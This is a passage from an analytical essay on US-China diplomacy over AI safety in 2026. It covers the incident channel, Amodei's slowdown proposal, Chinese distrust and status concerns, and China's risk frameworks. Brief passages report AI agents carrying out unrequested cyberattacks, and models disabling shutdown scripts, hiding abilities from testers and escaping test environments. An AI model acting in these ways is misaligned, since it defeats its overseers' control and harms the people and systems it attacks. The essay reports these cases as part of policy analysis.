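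The origin of the incident channel fits less well with a strong version of the status explanation. Bessent had publicly proposed it on September 20, so everyone following the talks knew it was an American idea. If accepting American ideas in public seriously damaged China's status, Beijing would have needed more than six days, or some way to disguise where the channel came from. It seems to have been enough for China to announce the channel in its own text, as one of eight results the two presidents had reached together.

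Beijing had also gained some public recognition by then. The Heritage Foundation's *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) quotes the White House endorsing a relationship based on "fairness and reciprocity" after the May summit. In September both governments wrote "respect, fairness, and reciprocity". Xi has wanted American presidents to accept "mutual respect" as a principle since at least 2021, so "respect" was probably added at China's request. The Chinese word for reciprocity in the September text, *duideng*, can also mean parity of rank. Trump could read the phrase as a reference to tariffs, while a Chinese reader could take it as recognition that the two countries are equals. There is no public evidence that Beijing gave anything on AI in exchange.

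#### Older examples

American and Chinese diplomats have used separate wordings for decades. When Kissinger brought a conventional draft communiqué to Beijing in October 1971, Zhou rejected it and proposed that each side state its own views where they disagreed, as they did in the Shanghai Communiqué of 1972. In the English text of the communiqué that established diplomatic relations from 1979, the United States "acknowledges" the Chinese position on Taiwan, while the Chinese text uses *chengren*, which usually means "recognises".

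The dispute over the 2001 plane collision off Hainan ended in a similar way. China had demanded an apology. Ambassador Prueher signed a letter saying the United States was "very sorry" for the pilot's death and for landing without verbal clearance. Chinese state media translated this as *shenbiao qianyi*, which is close to a deep apology, while American officials told their own public that they had not apologised. Gries describes the episode as a contest over face in which neither government could let itself be seen to give way.

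Separate wordings can lead to disputes later. Washington and Beijing still argue about what the US accepted on Taiwan. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House fact sheet on the 2026 agreement doesn't define what would count as an incident. No choice of name can fill that gap. "SI incidents" and "AI incidents" are the same thing only if the two governments later agree on which events to report.

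### Is face just a cliché?

Critics have good reason to be suspicious of explanations based on face. The American missionary Arthur Smith made "Face" the first chapter of *Chinese Characteristics*, a popular book of the 1890s that portrayed the Chinese as people with a strong instinct for theatre. Modern commentary can slip into the same habit and use face to explain whatever China does. Accepting an offer is said to gain face, refusing it to avoid losing face, and saying nothing to avoid both a refusal and a surrender.

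The scholarly version has this weakness too, because concern for status can lead China to accept a proposal as well as to refuse one. In *Social States* (2008), Alastair Iain Johnston argues that concern for its image helped to bring China into the nuclear test ban treaty in 1996, even though the treaty froze its testing well behind America's. Suppose that "face" gives acceptance, refusal and silence one chance in three each, while another explanation gives silence a 70% chance. Silence would then favor the other explanation by a likelihood ratio of about 2 to 1. An explanation that fits every outcome is less well supported than one that makes a definite prediction that turns out to be right.

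The status explanation can make definite predictions if its supporters specify which audience Beijing is worried about. Beijing's response should then depend on whether that audience is watching. An American proposal delivered privately, with no leak and no announcement planned, should do better than the same proposal made in a speech. If both meet the same silence, face probably isn't the cause. Another strong piece of evidence against the status explanation would be Beijing refusing a limit even after Washington let China rewrite the text, sponsor it and announce it first. And if Chinese officials publicly endorsed an American text they had no part in drafting, they could hardly have been very worried about looking subordinate.

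Status should also affect which changes Chinese negotiators ask for. Negotiators worried about standing will care about the title, the order of the names, the venue and whether the document says that China "agreed" or "joined", while those worried about the limit itself will try to change definitions, inspections and exceptions. Negotiators often do both, but if Washington concedes every question of form and they then object to the substance, form was not the real problem.

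The reporter's question on September 28, 2026 is a small example of the pressure that the theory assumes. According to Global Times' *China always participates in global AI governance with constructive, responsible attitude* (2026), a journalist told Guo that a bilateral dialogue was closer to the model Washington advocates and asked whether China had changed its position. Guo first said that the UN should remain the main channel for governing AI, and only then that China was willing to talk to the Americans. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, sees a similar concern behind Beijing's response to Amodei's essay, arguing that China wants an equal seat where countries set standards for AI. But an equal seat would bring influence as well as prestige, so a government with no interest in prestige would want one too.

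### Washington also stays out

The United States has also turned down texts that it did not shape, but the change of administration in January 2025 explains this better than authorship does. It sponsored or joined all six texts in the table from 2023 and 2024, and neither of the two since. Vice President JD Vance objected to content at the Paris summit, saying that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry. RSIS adds that relations between the United States and Europe were tense at A Coruña because of fears that Washington would annex Greenland.

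Even so, some American statements sound much like the Chinese ones that people attribute to face. Two days after the September agreement, Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, had said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and had rejected any "globalist scheme of control". Washington had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that on November 19, Trump opposed global AI rules in the same city where Xi was calling for the two countries to coordinate on AI safety.

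Kratsios was presumably reassuring Americans who would dislike their government taking instructions from foreigners. Most observers in Washington would call that defending sovereignty or representing voters, and few would infer that the United States was negotiating in bad faith. A Chinese spokesperson who insists on China's own name for a dialogue may be reassuring a different audience in much the same way.

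## Distrust of American motives

Letting China write the text would not help if Chinese leaders think the limit itself is a way to keep their country behind. If both sides slow down by the same amount, the country that is ahead stays ahead, so a government in second place may refuse a limit even if it agrees that the technology is dangerous. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, predict that China will reject any deal that puts it "permanently in second place".

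Suppose mutual restraint would be worth 4 to Beijing because it makes AI safer, and getting stuck in second place would be worth −10. If Beijing puts the probability that the US offer would leave it stuck there at q, accepting is worth 4 − 10q compared with no agreement, so Beijing accepts only if q is below 40%. At 30% the offer is worth 1, and at 60% it is worth −2. A government that saw no value in restraint would refuse at any q, and outsiders could not tell its refusal from one caused by distrust. They could only find out by lowering q and seeing whether the answer changed.

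China has rejected a limit for this kind of reason before. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban nuclear tests everywhere except underground. China, a little over a year before its own first test, called the treaty a fraud meant to protect the three powers' monopoly. But in 1996 it signed the comprehensive test ban after about 45 tests, compared with more than 1,000 by the United States. So Chinese leaders can accept a limit that leaves them behind once they have what they think they need. It's much less clear how much AI capability they would think they need.

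### Where the suspicion comes from

Chinese officials can quote American officials to support their distrust of American motives. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then President Biden's National Security Adviser, said that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. Three weeks later the Commerce Department announced sweeping export controls on advanced chips, which Washington said were meant to keep the chips out of Chinese weapons programmes. In March 2023 Xi told political advisers that Western countries led by the United States were practising "containment, encirclement and suppression" against China, and in October his Global AI Governance Initiative opposed "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures".

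Beijing was therefore making this complaint well before Amodei called for a slowdown, which is some evidence that it did not invent the complaint to avoid answering him.

### The appeal of September 12, 2026

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had started to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody had asked for, in an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face. He did not want developers to stop training models, only to take enough time to make them safe. His plan had three steps:

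1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the sort of access its employees have. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of progress, with help from their governments.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, "to the extent this is possible".

China enters Amodei's plan at the third step, and he wrote that pacing AI globally would require its cooperation. But *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he also wanted Washington to keep advanced chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, and to act against smugglers and the remote use of data centres abroad. *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (People's Daily Online, 2026), a reprinted Global Times report, highlights his hope that these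 measures would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

The chip restrictions are integral to the essay's argument. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard 2026) explains that Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects would overtake them. If American companies are eight months ahead, they can spend up to eight months on safety, and if export controls stretch the lead to eighteen months, they can spend up to eighteen. An American reader correctly sees the controls as a way to gain time for safety work, and a Chinese reader, also correctly, sees a plan in which the United States slows down only as long as China stays behind.

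Anthropic's earlier publications would not have reassured Chinese readers. In a paper on where the AI competition between America and China might stand in 2028, Anthropic urged America and its allies "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up".

#### The replies from China

The Global Times replied first, in a September 13 editorial that said Amodei really wanted to "exclude China from the global AI governance system", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). The editorial also said that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI, so it at least used the language of AI safety. BNN Bloomberg's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reports that a top Chinese security official published an essay the same day accusing "certain nations" of using their advantages in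 AI to hold back innovation elsewhere.

In the foreign ministry's rebuke on September 14, Guo Jiakun condemned fear-mongering and called for "open and inclusive development of AI", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In the remarks that Xinhua quotes, he did not mention chips or say whether China would ever slow down. In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, Leicht and Singer (2026) interpret the reply as a rejection of slowing down that probably reflects geopolitics "rather than a permanent stance".

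The commerce ministry may not have been replying to the essay. Stan reports that the ministry called the essay further proof that the US was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". ABC News instead connects the ministry's criticism of American ambitions to the dispute over distillation, which had begun a few days earlier. If ABC News is right, the ministry may have been answering the US government.

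Chinese commentators went into more detail. Xiang Ligang, who writes on telecoms policy, told the Global Times that Amodei contradicted himself by asking for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University thought Amodei was protecting Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open-source models. Liu Shaoshan, a robotics researcher who once worked with Amodei, said that a company's policy importance and market value rise when people believe its product will decide the future of civilisation.

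Only Xiang's argument is about American strategy towards China. Xiao and Liu describe a company looking after its own profits, which it might do even if Washington did not want to contain China. Many Americans said the same thing about the essay.

Four days after Guo's comment, Global Times' *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown* (2026) more directly accused the companies calling for a slowdown of professing restraint while carrying on as before. It pointed out that they were still adding computing power, releasing models and preparing to sell shares. American critics make the same accusation against Beijing. Global Times' accusation was premature, since Amodei had published his plan less than a week earlier and most of it needed other companies or governments to act.

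According to Qi (2026), in *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, some Chinese experts went further and said that Americans who wanted to slow down and Americans who opposed any moratorium shared the aim of containing China. Someone who believes this has stopped testing the belief, much as Dulles had stopped testing his view of the Soviet Union, because neither an American proposal to slow down nor a refusal could count as evidence against it. But scholars speaking to a state newspaper may speak in more absolute terms than the officials who handle American proposals.

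### Six days after the rebuke

On September 20, Chinese officials met Bessent's team in New York and discussed AI. The American side had left out the chip restrictions this time, but almost everything else was different too, so the meeting doesn't show that Beijing had been objecting to the restrictions.

| | Amodei's essay | The Treasury talks |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | A company's chief executive | The US government |
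| Request | Slower AI development, eventually worldwide | An exchange of views and a way to report serious incidents |
| Chip restrictions | Recommended in the same text | A separate US policy, still in force |
| Likely effect on China's rank | Could fix it in second place | Almost none |
| Setting | A published essay | A meeting of delegations that also handled trade |
| Preparation with China | None reported | Under way since the May summit |
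| Timing | 12 days before the two presidents met | 4 days before |
| Who answered | A spokesperson, when a reporter asked | Vice-Premier He Lifeng's delegation |

The talks show that Beijing was willing to discuss AI dangers with Americans that month, despite the foreign ministry's rebuke. They don't show a change of mind, since the two governments were already preparing them when the ministry issued the rebuke.

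Accepting talks while avoiding a slowdown also does little to distinguish distrust from bad faith. A government that feared a trap would do this, and so would one that was determined to race but wanted to look responsible.

The fact that export controls stayed in place is slightly more useful evidence. Beijing agreed to the regular dialogue and the incident channel within a week of the New York talks, even though looser chip controls were one of Xi's main requests for the summit, according to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026). So the controls don't prevent every agreement on AI. This fits the mechanism described above, because telling the other side about an accident does not lock either country into second place.

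Roytburg reports that three days after the New York talks, Amodei asked the UN Security Council to start with small agreements, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then develop ways to verify commitments, and then build a global alert system. These proposals offer a better comparison because they have the same sponsor as the essay but are much closer to what the Treasury wanted. Chinese officials' reaction to them would help show whether they dismissed the essay mainly because of its content or because it came from Amodei.

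### Geneva, May 2024

The same complaint had come up in the first US-China government talks on AI. Biden and Xi agreed to the talks at their summit near San Francisco in November 2023, and mid-level officials met in Geneva on May 14, 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, and Yang Tao of the Chinese foreign ministry led the Chinese side.

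After the meeting on shared AI risks, the White House called the discussion "candid and constructive" and said the Americans had raised concerns about the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese account was also positive about the exchange, but said that China had "expressed a stern stance on the US restrictions and pressure" on its AI sector, as RSIS quotes it.

The Chinese complaint had some substance. RSIS cites a Reuters report from that month that Washington was considering extending export controls from chips to AI software. A Chinese diplomat could reasonably ask what a safety dialogue was for if Washington was preparing new restrictions at the same time. Two years later, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised much the same question in the Associated Press story that ABC News carried. If Washington wants China's help with safety while restricting its access to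 computing power, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?"

It is unclear why no second round followed. China's account of Sullivan's August 2024 talks in Beijing listed a second AI dialogue among the things the two sides had arranged. In November, Biden and Xi issued their joint statement on human control of nuclear weapons. Then Washington tightened its chip controls again in December, and Trump took office in January. RSIS had warned just after the Geneva meeting that a Trump administration might suspend the talks.

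Beijing agreed in August to another round of the dialogue, when the chip controls were already almost two years old, so distrust over chips was probably not enough to end it. Beijing may have changed its mind because of the December controls. But the American election is at least as good an explanation, since few governments want to start a technical dialogue with an administration that is about to leave. The new American government could also have asked for the second round at any time in 2025, so the missing round is not clearly a Chinese non-response.

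### Discounting an offer because a rival made it

Distrust can also come from a general tendency to value a proposal less after learning that an opponent made it, which psychologists call reactive devaluation. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger described the effect in *Barriers to Conflict Resolution* (1991), drawing on experiments they had run with colleagues at Stanford.

In one experiment, researchers asked American pedestrians about a plan for deep cuts in US and Soviet nuclear weapons, and varied only who had supposedly proposed it.

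| Supposed author | Share who thought the plan even-handed or good for the US |
|---|---|
| President Reagan | 90% |
| Unnamed policy analysts | 80% |
| Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev | 44% |

Compared with the unnamed analysts, Reagan's name added 10 points and Gorbachev's subtracted 36, so most of the difference between the two leaders came from a penalty for the rival.

Another experiment, based on a real dispute at Stanford, found that students valued a compromise less when the university seemed ready to grant it. Students wanted the university to sell its shares in companies that did business in South Africa under apartheid. In one compromise, the university would immediately sell its shares in companies that worked with the South African police and army. In the other, it would set a two-year deadline for reform and sell everything if the deadline passed. When students heard that the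 university was about to adopt the deadline, 85% rated the immediate partial sale as the bigger concession. Only 40% did when they heard that it was about to adopt the partial sale, compared with 69% when they heard that neither was imminent.

*Reactive Devaluation of an "Israeli" vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal* (Maoz, Ward, Katz and Ross, 2002) tested the idea in the Israeli-Palestinian conflict. Israeli Jews read a peace proposal that the Israeli government had written. Those who thought it came from the Palestinians rated it less favourably than those who knew it was Israeli.

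Some of this discounting is sensible. An opponent rarely proposes something that would hurt it, so an American in the 1980s could reasonably suspect that Gorbachev had seen an advantage in the plan. But by the same reasoning, someone who has studied a proposal closely should care less about who wrote it. In the Israeli study, participants could read the terms, yet their judgments still depended on which side was named as the author.

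The participants in these experiments were pedestrians, students and other members of the public, not Chinese officials reading an American draft. Officials have more time and expert advice, but being fooled could also hurt their careers. The 36-point penalty is therefore a poor guide to the size of the effect among Chinese officials. The experiments are better evidence that the effect exists in several very different disputes. Americans may also be discounting Chinese proposals, such as the no-first-use treaty, for the same reason.

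Reactive devaluation and concern for status both make a proposal's author matter. But reactive devaluation can occur without concern for status, since the pedestrians were giving a private opinion to a stranger and had no public standing to protect. Delivering an American proposal quietly should therefore help if Beijing is worried about status, but not if Chinese officials think less of the proposal because it is American. A neutral author could help in either case.

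### Was there an American policy to answer?

In the same weeks, Trump publicly rejected the slowdown that Amodei wanted. On September 14 he described calls to slow AI down as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, according to BNN Bloomberg. On September 24, just before meeting Xi, he posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China agreed. He added, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!", meaning the Justice Department. A few hours later Xi stood beside him and said that both countries had a responsibility to make sure AI was "always under human control", as Roytburg reports.

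In Shenzhen on November 19, Xi again called for coordination and Trump again opposed global rules. EconoTimes reports that Trump did accept that AI had harmful elements needing careful management. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump* (2026), Trump also asked for closer cooperation on "super intelligence", in the same sentence as farm products and energy.

An analyst who wants to know whether China reciprocated American restraint first has to find the restraint.

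- The slowdown was a proposal by company executives. Leicht and Singer say that the government would have to endorse it, remove legal barriers to it and eventually take it abroad, and that Trump had shown no interest. Bessent had ruled out a pause four days before the essay appeared.
- The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from late September, encouraged steps across the American industry similar to the embedded evaluators that Anthropic had adopted, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. That is restraint of a mild sort, but it was addressed to American companies.
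- The incident channel was a real request from one government to the other, and China agreed to it in six days.

The US government had also rejected a slowdown, so it had made no offer for China to refuse. People who cite the Chinese government's September rebuke as proof that Beijing won't match American restraint overlook this.

Beijing may also have been confused about this, or found it useful to seem so. Stan remarks that the commerce ministry treated a personal blog post as if it were White House policy. Amodei had made that easy by writing that he agreed with Bessent about the danger of a Chinese lead. China's leading companies seldom contradict their government on foreign policy, so Chinese officials might have assumed that American companies and officials had coordinated. But Trump publicly attacked the idea that same day, so any confusion should not have lasted long.

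None of this proves that Xi wanted restraint. EconoTimes notes that the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the November meeting describes no specific safety mechanism. Because Trump was certain to reject binding rules, Xi could also call for coordination and look responsible without any risk that Trump would accept and ask for inspections in China in return. An insincere leader could easily have made the same call as a sincere one, so analysts will learn more when an American president replies with a specific limit.

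### Distrust as an excuse

A sceptic can reply that Beijing's distrust is too convenient. The United States will probably always restrict some technology, so China will always have a reason to decline US proposals. The complaint also lets Chinese diplomats ask for chips whenever Americans ask for safety measures. McGuire reads the Geneva meeting in roughly this way. Others make the same complaint. According to Roytburg, Pakistan told the Security Council in September that safety measures "must not become instruments of denial of technology". But Pakistan is close to Beijing and a founding member of the AI organisation that China launched in July, so its statement is weak support for the complaint.

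China's behaviour in 2025 counts against the simplest version of this argument, which is that China complains only to get chips. In April, Washington stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China, and in July it said that sales could resume. Chinese regulators then summoned Nvidia to explain whether the chips contained "backdoors", and officials reportedly discouraged Chinese companies from buying them. They may have really feared American sabotage, wanted Chinese chipmakers to keep their customers, or thought they could hold out for a better chip. Whatever the reason, they gave up useful chips, which people seldom do just to support an excuse.

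The best way to test professed distrust is to remove the term Beijing objects to and see whether its answer changes. Suppose Washington proposed a limit on AI alongside a promise to widen its lead, China refused, and Washington then proposed the same limit without the promise. Suppose also that a sincerely distrustful government would accept the second version 40% of the time, and a government using distrust as an excuse 10% of the time. Acceptance would then be four times as likely if the distrust were sincere. A second refusal would be weaker evidence, only 1.5 times as likely if the distrust were an excuse (90% against 60%), because one change may not be enough to persuade a government with years of grievances.

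The test fails if removing the term would benefit China whatever its motives. If Washington lifted its chip controls in return for a limit, a government that planned to ignore the limit might be just as likely to accept as one that planned to keep it, because either would get the chips. Washington would do better to change something that matters only to a government afraid of falling permanently behind. For example, it could keep the controls but let either side leave the agreement if the gap between them grew.

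Nobody has run this test on Amodei's proposal. In his November sequel he praised the incident channel and again asked the United States to pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". This is consistent with his argument that the US lead is what makes slowing down safe. Goldstein and Salib also want Washington to be ready to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. Such pressure might well make China more likely to sign. But it would also give Chinese officials another reason to think that Americans mean to keep them behind, and a signature obtained that way would be weak evidence that they had ever wanted restraint.

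## A different reading of the risk

Washington could remove everything Beijing distrusts from an offer and still get no answer, because Chinese officials might not think the limit is worth having. Governments seldom give up much to prevent a danger they consider remote. They may not even reply, since a reply takes several ministries' time and a frank one ("we don't think this is a problem") could look reckless.

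Suppose Washington proposes that both countries hold back any model that shows signs of evading human control. Suppose also that losing control of AI would do 1,000 units of damage, and that the limit would halve the chance of this but set each country back 10 units through delay. If p is the probability of losing control without the limit, the limit prevents 500p units of expected damage, so a government should accept if p is above 2%. An American official who puts p at 5% expects a net gain of 15 units. A Chinese official who puts it at 0.5% expects a net loss of 7.5 units, and can ignore the proposal without any ill will.

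The two might also agree on p but disagree about how much harm a delay would do. If the Chinese official thinks a delay would do China 30 units of harm, because the country is already behind and is counting on AI for growth, p has to be above 6% to justify the delay, and the American's 5% is not enough. A government can also consider falling behind a greater danger than losing control.

### What the official documents list

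China's fullest official list of AI dangers is in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, writes it under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration. The committee published the framework in September 2024 and revised it in September 2025 and September 2026. It is guidance for developers and regulators, not law.

Loss of control has become more prominent each time. In 2024 the committee listed it last. It said nobody could rule out that future AI would acquire resources, copy itself and seek power, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). In 2025 it added that AI might first make a sudden leap in intelligence, and made "preventing loss of control" one of its governing principles.

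By 2026 loss of control had become a present concern as well as a future one. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) warns in its preface that AI has begun to improve itself and that its development could exceed human foresight and control. It also describes models that disabled shutdown scripts, hid their abilities from testers, or broke out of a test environment and into real computer systems. The last example is probably the July intrusion by OpenAI's agents that Amodei cited in his essay.

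The 2026 version has a separate heading for hacking, where the committee says that AI lets unskilled attackers carry out complex operations and that agents might start attacks without being told to. Chinese documents generally give less attention to biological misuse. The 2024 framework did mention AI helping people to learn about nuclear or biochemical weapons, according to Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*. But the arms control white paper that the State Council's information office published in November 2025 discussed AI in connection with dangerous chemicals and not with biology, according to AI Safety in China. The focus on chemicals may only be because China had just co-hosted a workshop on AI and chemical safety.

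The committee also counts American export controls as a safety risk. It writes that "individual countries" use them to cut off supplies of chips, software and tools, and it lists this beside flaws in computing hardware. In its principles, it calls promoting AI innovation the "first priority". Judged by the committee's list, an American proposal to slow down for safety could therefore make one of the dangers worse.

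| Danger | In the framework | In other Chinese documents |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | Last on the list in 2024, a governing principle from 2025, observed cases in 2026 | "Medium-low priority" in a ministry think tank's 2025 report |
| Biological and chemical misuse | Mentioned since 2024 | Only chemicals in the 2025 arms control white paper |
| Hacking | Its own heading in 2026 | A main concern of both the think tank and the state security minister |
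| Social stability | Unlawful or false output appears under several headings | First in the minister's 2026 article |
| Falling behind | Supply cut-offs count as a risk, and innovation is the "first priority" | The minister calls for stronger domestic technology |

The order in which the framework lists risks is a poor guide to priorities, though. The committee sorts risks by where they come from, starting with flaws in the technology, then misuse, then wider effects on society. "Hallucination", when a model makes things up, comes first among the model flaws, but the committee presumably doesn't think it is worse than a cyberattack on the power grid. Changes to the text from year to year are better evidence of its priorities.

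Experts working with the World Internet Conference, a body close to the Cyberspace Administration, go further than the standards committee. In 2025 the conference's AI committee published a report by about 40 Chinese and foreign contributors, led by Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge. They wrote that AI could threaten "even human survival" and proposed emergency procedures for suspending dangerous experiments and withdrawing models, as well as joint restrictions on AI in sensitive work on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

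The committee's next report, on frontier AI safety, came out in November 2026. *Despite Huang Scandal, US-China AI Safety Dialogue Still Seems on Track* (MacCarthy, 2026) says that the report uses "Western-style vocabulary and threat assessments" and that China is ready to move beyond regulating content to addressing hacking, biological weapons and human control of AI. That may be reading too much into an expert report. In 2025 the official accounts of the conference's main sessions barely mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. At the 2026 conference Premier Li Qiang talked about openness and opposed a "digital iron curtain" (Tao and Yin, 2026, *China champions open AI co-op at Wuzhen Summit*).

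### What officials, experts and companies seem to believe

A September 2026 article by Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, gave an unusually full account of how a security official ranks the dangers of AI. It appeared in a magazine affiliated with the Cyberspace Administration. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that he listed six kinds of risk, beginning with political security. He worried that hostile forces could use fake audio, fake video and automated accounts to divide society, and that a convincing fabrication involving a senior leader could set off unrest.

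Chen did take powerful models seriously, but the ones he named were American. According to The Straits Times, he wrote that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could seriously endanger China's critical infrastructure. His remedies, none of which would slow Chinese developers, were stronger party leadership, tighter control of data and online information, better monitoring and more domestic technology.

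SCSP, an American think tank that studies technological competition with China, concludes that the main Chinese debate is about control versus speed, whereas Americans argue about safety versus speed. It says the state security ministry and the Cyberspace Administration want to control information, while the planning commission and the industry ministry want companies and households to adopt AI quickly. The government aims for adoption of new smart devices and AI agents to exceed 70% by 2027 and 90% by 2030. SCSP thinks the officials and scientists who worry mainly about frontier risks have much less authority than either camp. It also finds little sign in public Chinese military doctrine that anyone wants restraint.

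The most explicit ranking comes from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry. In a November 2025 report, it ranked risks by their severity, their likelihood and the maturity of the technology. It gave loss of control "medium-low priority" because the harm would be very great but was unlikely to happen soon. An official who had read this would have had a sincere reason to give an American proposal on loss of control low priority.

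CAICT was more worried about hacking and had tested for it. It assessed 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Zhipu, and rated nine as medium risk and two as high risk. Non-experts got working attack code in 32.7% of attempts.

Surveys are less help. There seems to be no public survey of Chinese officials on AI risk. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2018) reports a 2016 survey of 352 machine learning researchers on when AI would outperform people at every task. Those who had taken their first degree in Asia gave it an even chance within 30 years, against 74 years for those from North America. The Asian group therefore did not think very powerful AI was further away, but the survey is old, it doesn't cover China separately, and a person can expect powerful AI soon without fearing it. The Chinese public is more optimistic about AI than the American public. In a 2024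 Ipsos poll of about 1,000 people in each country, 83% of Chinese respondents and 39% of Americans thought that products using AI had more benefits than drawbacks. Ipsos cautions that its Chinese respondents are more urban and educated than the population.

Chinese scholars also disagree with each other. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences wants the State Council to have the legal power to suspend AI systems that could threaten human survival, though he concedes that Chinese lawyers are divided on whether the country needs a general AI law. Su Ruolin and Jia Kai (2025), of Shanghai Jiao Tong University, argue that comparisons between AI and nuclear technology mislead people about the danger and the remedy. Someone who accepts their argument could support limits on AI and still see little point in an American offer modelled on arms control.

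Terminology also causes problems. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so a conversation about AI *anquan* can cover both runaway models and forbidden speech. A 2025 glossary from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy found that Chinese writers had no settled definition of "loss of control" for AI.

The evidence from companies changed a good deal during 2026. *The AI arms race has a new front* (Thorbecke, 2026) cites an analysis of 857 model releases, apparently Chinese, from 2021 to September 15, 2026. Developers published a safety report with only 3.6% of them, or about 31. In the autumn, however, Tencent published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model that included outside evaluations of frontier risks, and DeepSeek paid a third party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Zhipu's co-founder Tang Jie said that self-improving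 AI systems would require international cooperation.

Other company staff still emphasize different risks. *让AI走向开放，让治理跟上发展* (龚, 王 and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the Wuzhen conference in November, Fu Hongyu of Alibaba's research institute singled out the accuracy and values of AI-generated content. He also mentioned the digital divide. Many governments in poorer countries would probably agree with him that being left without AI is a serious danger.

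### Does China do at home what it won't promise abroad?

An analyst can check what Chinese leaders believe by looking at what they make their own companies do. If Beijing enforces a limit at home but declines to promise it abroad, it evidently thinks the danger is real, and the obstacle to an agreement is more likely to be distrust, status or the wording. If it neither promises nor enforces the limit, it may think the danger is remote. Promising a limit abroad and ignoring it at home would be a sign of bad faith.

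The test works best on measures that slow AI development only a little. A government that fears losing control of AI might still not slow its own developers, because it expects others to race ahead. It has much less reason to avoid safety tests or accident reports. Three measures show how uneven the record is.

| Measure | Binding rule | Guidance | Enforcement and practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing models before public release | Yes, since 2023, mainly for content | Outside safety assessments allowed | Regulators act against unregistered and unlawful services |
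| Keeping agents under human control | Apparently none that is specific to frontier models | Guidelines of May 2026 and the 2026 framework | Little public evidence so far |
| Withholding the most dangerous capabilities | None announced | None announced | Some companies limit or withhold models |

#### Testing before release

China has done more than the US to make testing compulsory. Under rules from 2023, a company must assess the security of a generative AI service that could influence public opinion, and register it, before offering it to the public. By the end of 2024, 302 services had registered. The authorities enforce these rules. The Cyberspace Administration said that in the first stage of a campaign in the spring of 2025, it dealt with more than 3,500 AI products that broke the rules.

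But the tests mostly cover what a model says. The technical standard of February 2024 lists 31 risks, starting with content that violates "core socialist values", and none involves hacking ability or escaping control. A developer needs at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of the sampled answers must be acceptable. The 2023 rules also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public, which could include its most capable ones.

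So China already requires something resembling what an American might propose, but for a different reason. Beijing could add hacking tests to the same system without much extra work. It has not yet made them a general condition of release, which suggests that it still gives content a higher priority than hacking.

#### Human control of agents

In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other agencies issued guidelines on AI agents. Under the guidelines, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times reports that the guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a risk. Such guidelines normally carry no penalties of their own.

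Binding law has moved more slowly. The AI clause in the revised Cybersecurity Law adds no new legal requirements, as AI Safety in China pointed out, and new guidelines on AI emergencies mention frontier risks only briefly. The Supreme People's Court has since issued an opinion on liability for AI. Under the official commentary, the more autonomous a system is, the more care its developer owes, according to *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)* (Yablonskaya, 2026). This gives companies a reason to be careful, but courts can apply it only after someone has been harmed.

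Suppose there is a 60% chance that a government that feared losing control of AI but distrusted Washington would have made a specific binding rule by now, and a 10% chance that a government that thought the danger remote would have done so. The absence of such a rule is then 2.25 times as likely if the government thinks the danger remote (90% against 40%). This is useful but limited evidence, and it could soon be out of date. Thorbecke reports that Chinese officials recently announced plans for legislation on the whole life cycle of AI. The US would not do especially well on this test either, since the White House accord with American developers is voluntary.

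#### Limits on the strongest models

The curbs on foreign access that Chinese officials were considering in July would do more commercial harm, because open models have won Chinese companies users worldwide. AsiaOne linked the idea to concern about the hacking potential of Mythos. If Beijing went ahead, it would show that officials will give up some foreign business to keep a capability from people who might misuse it.

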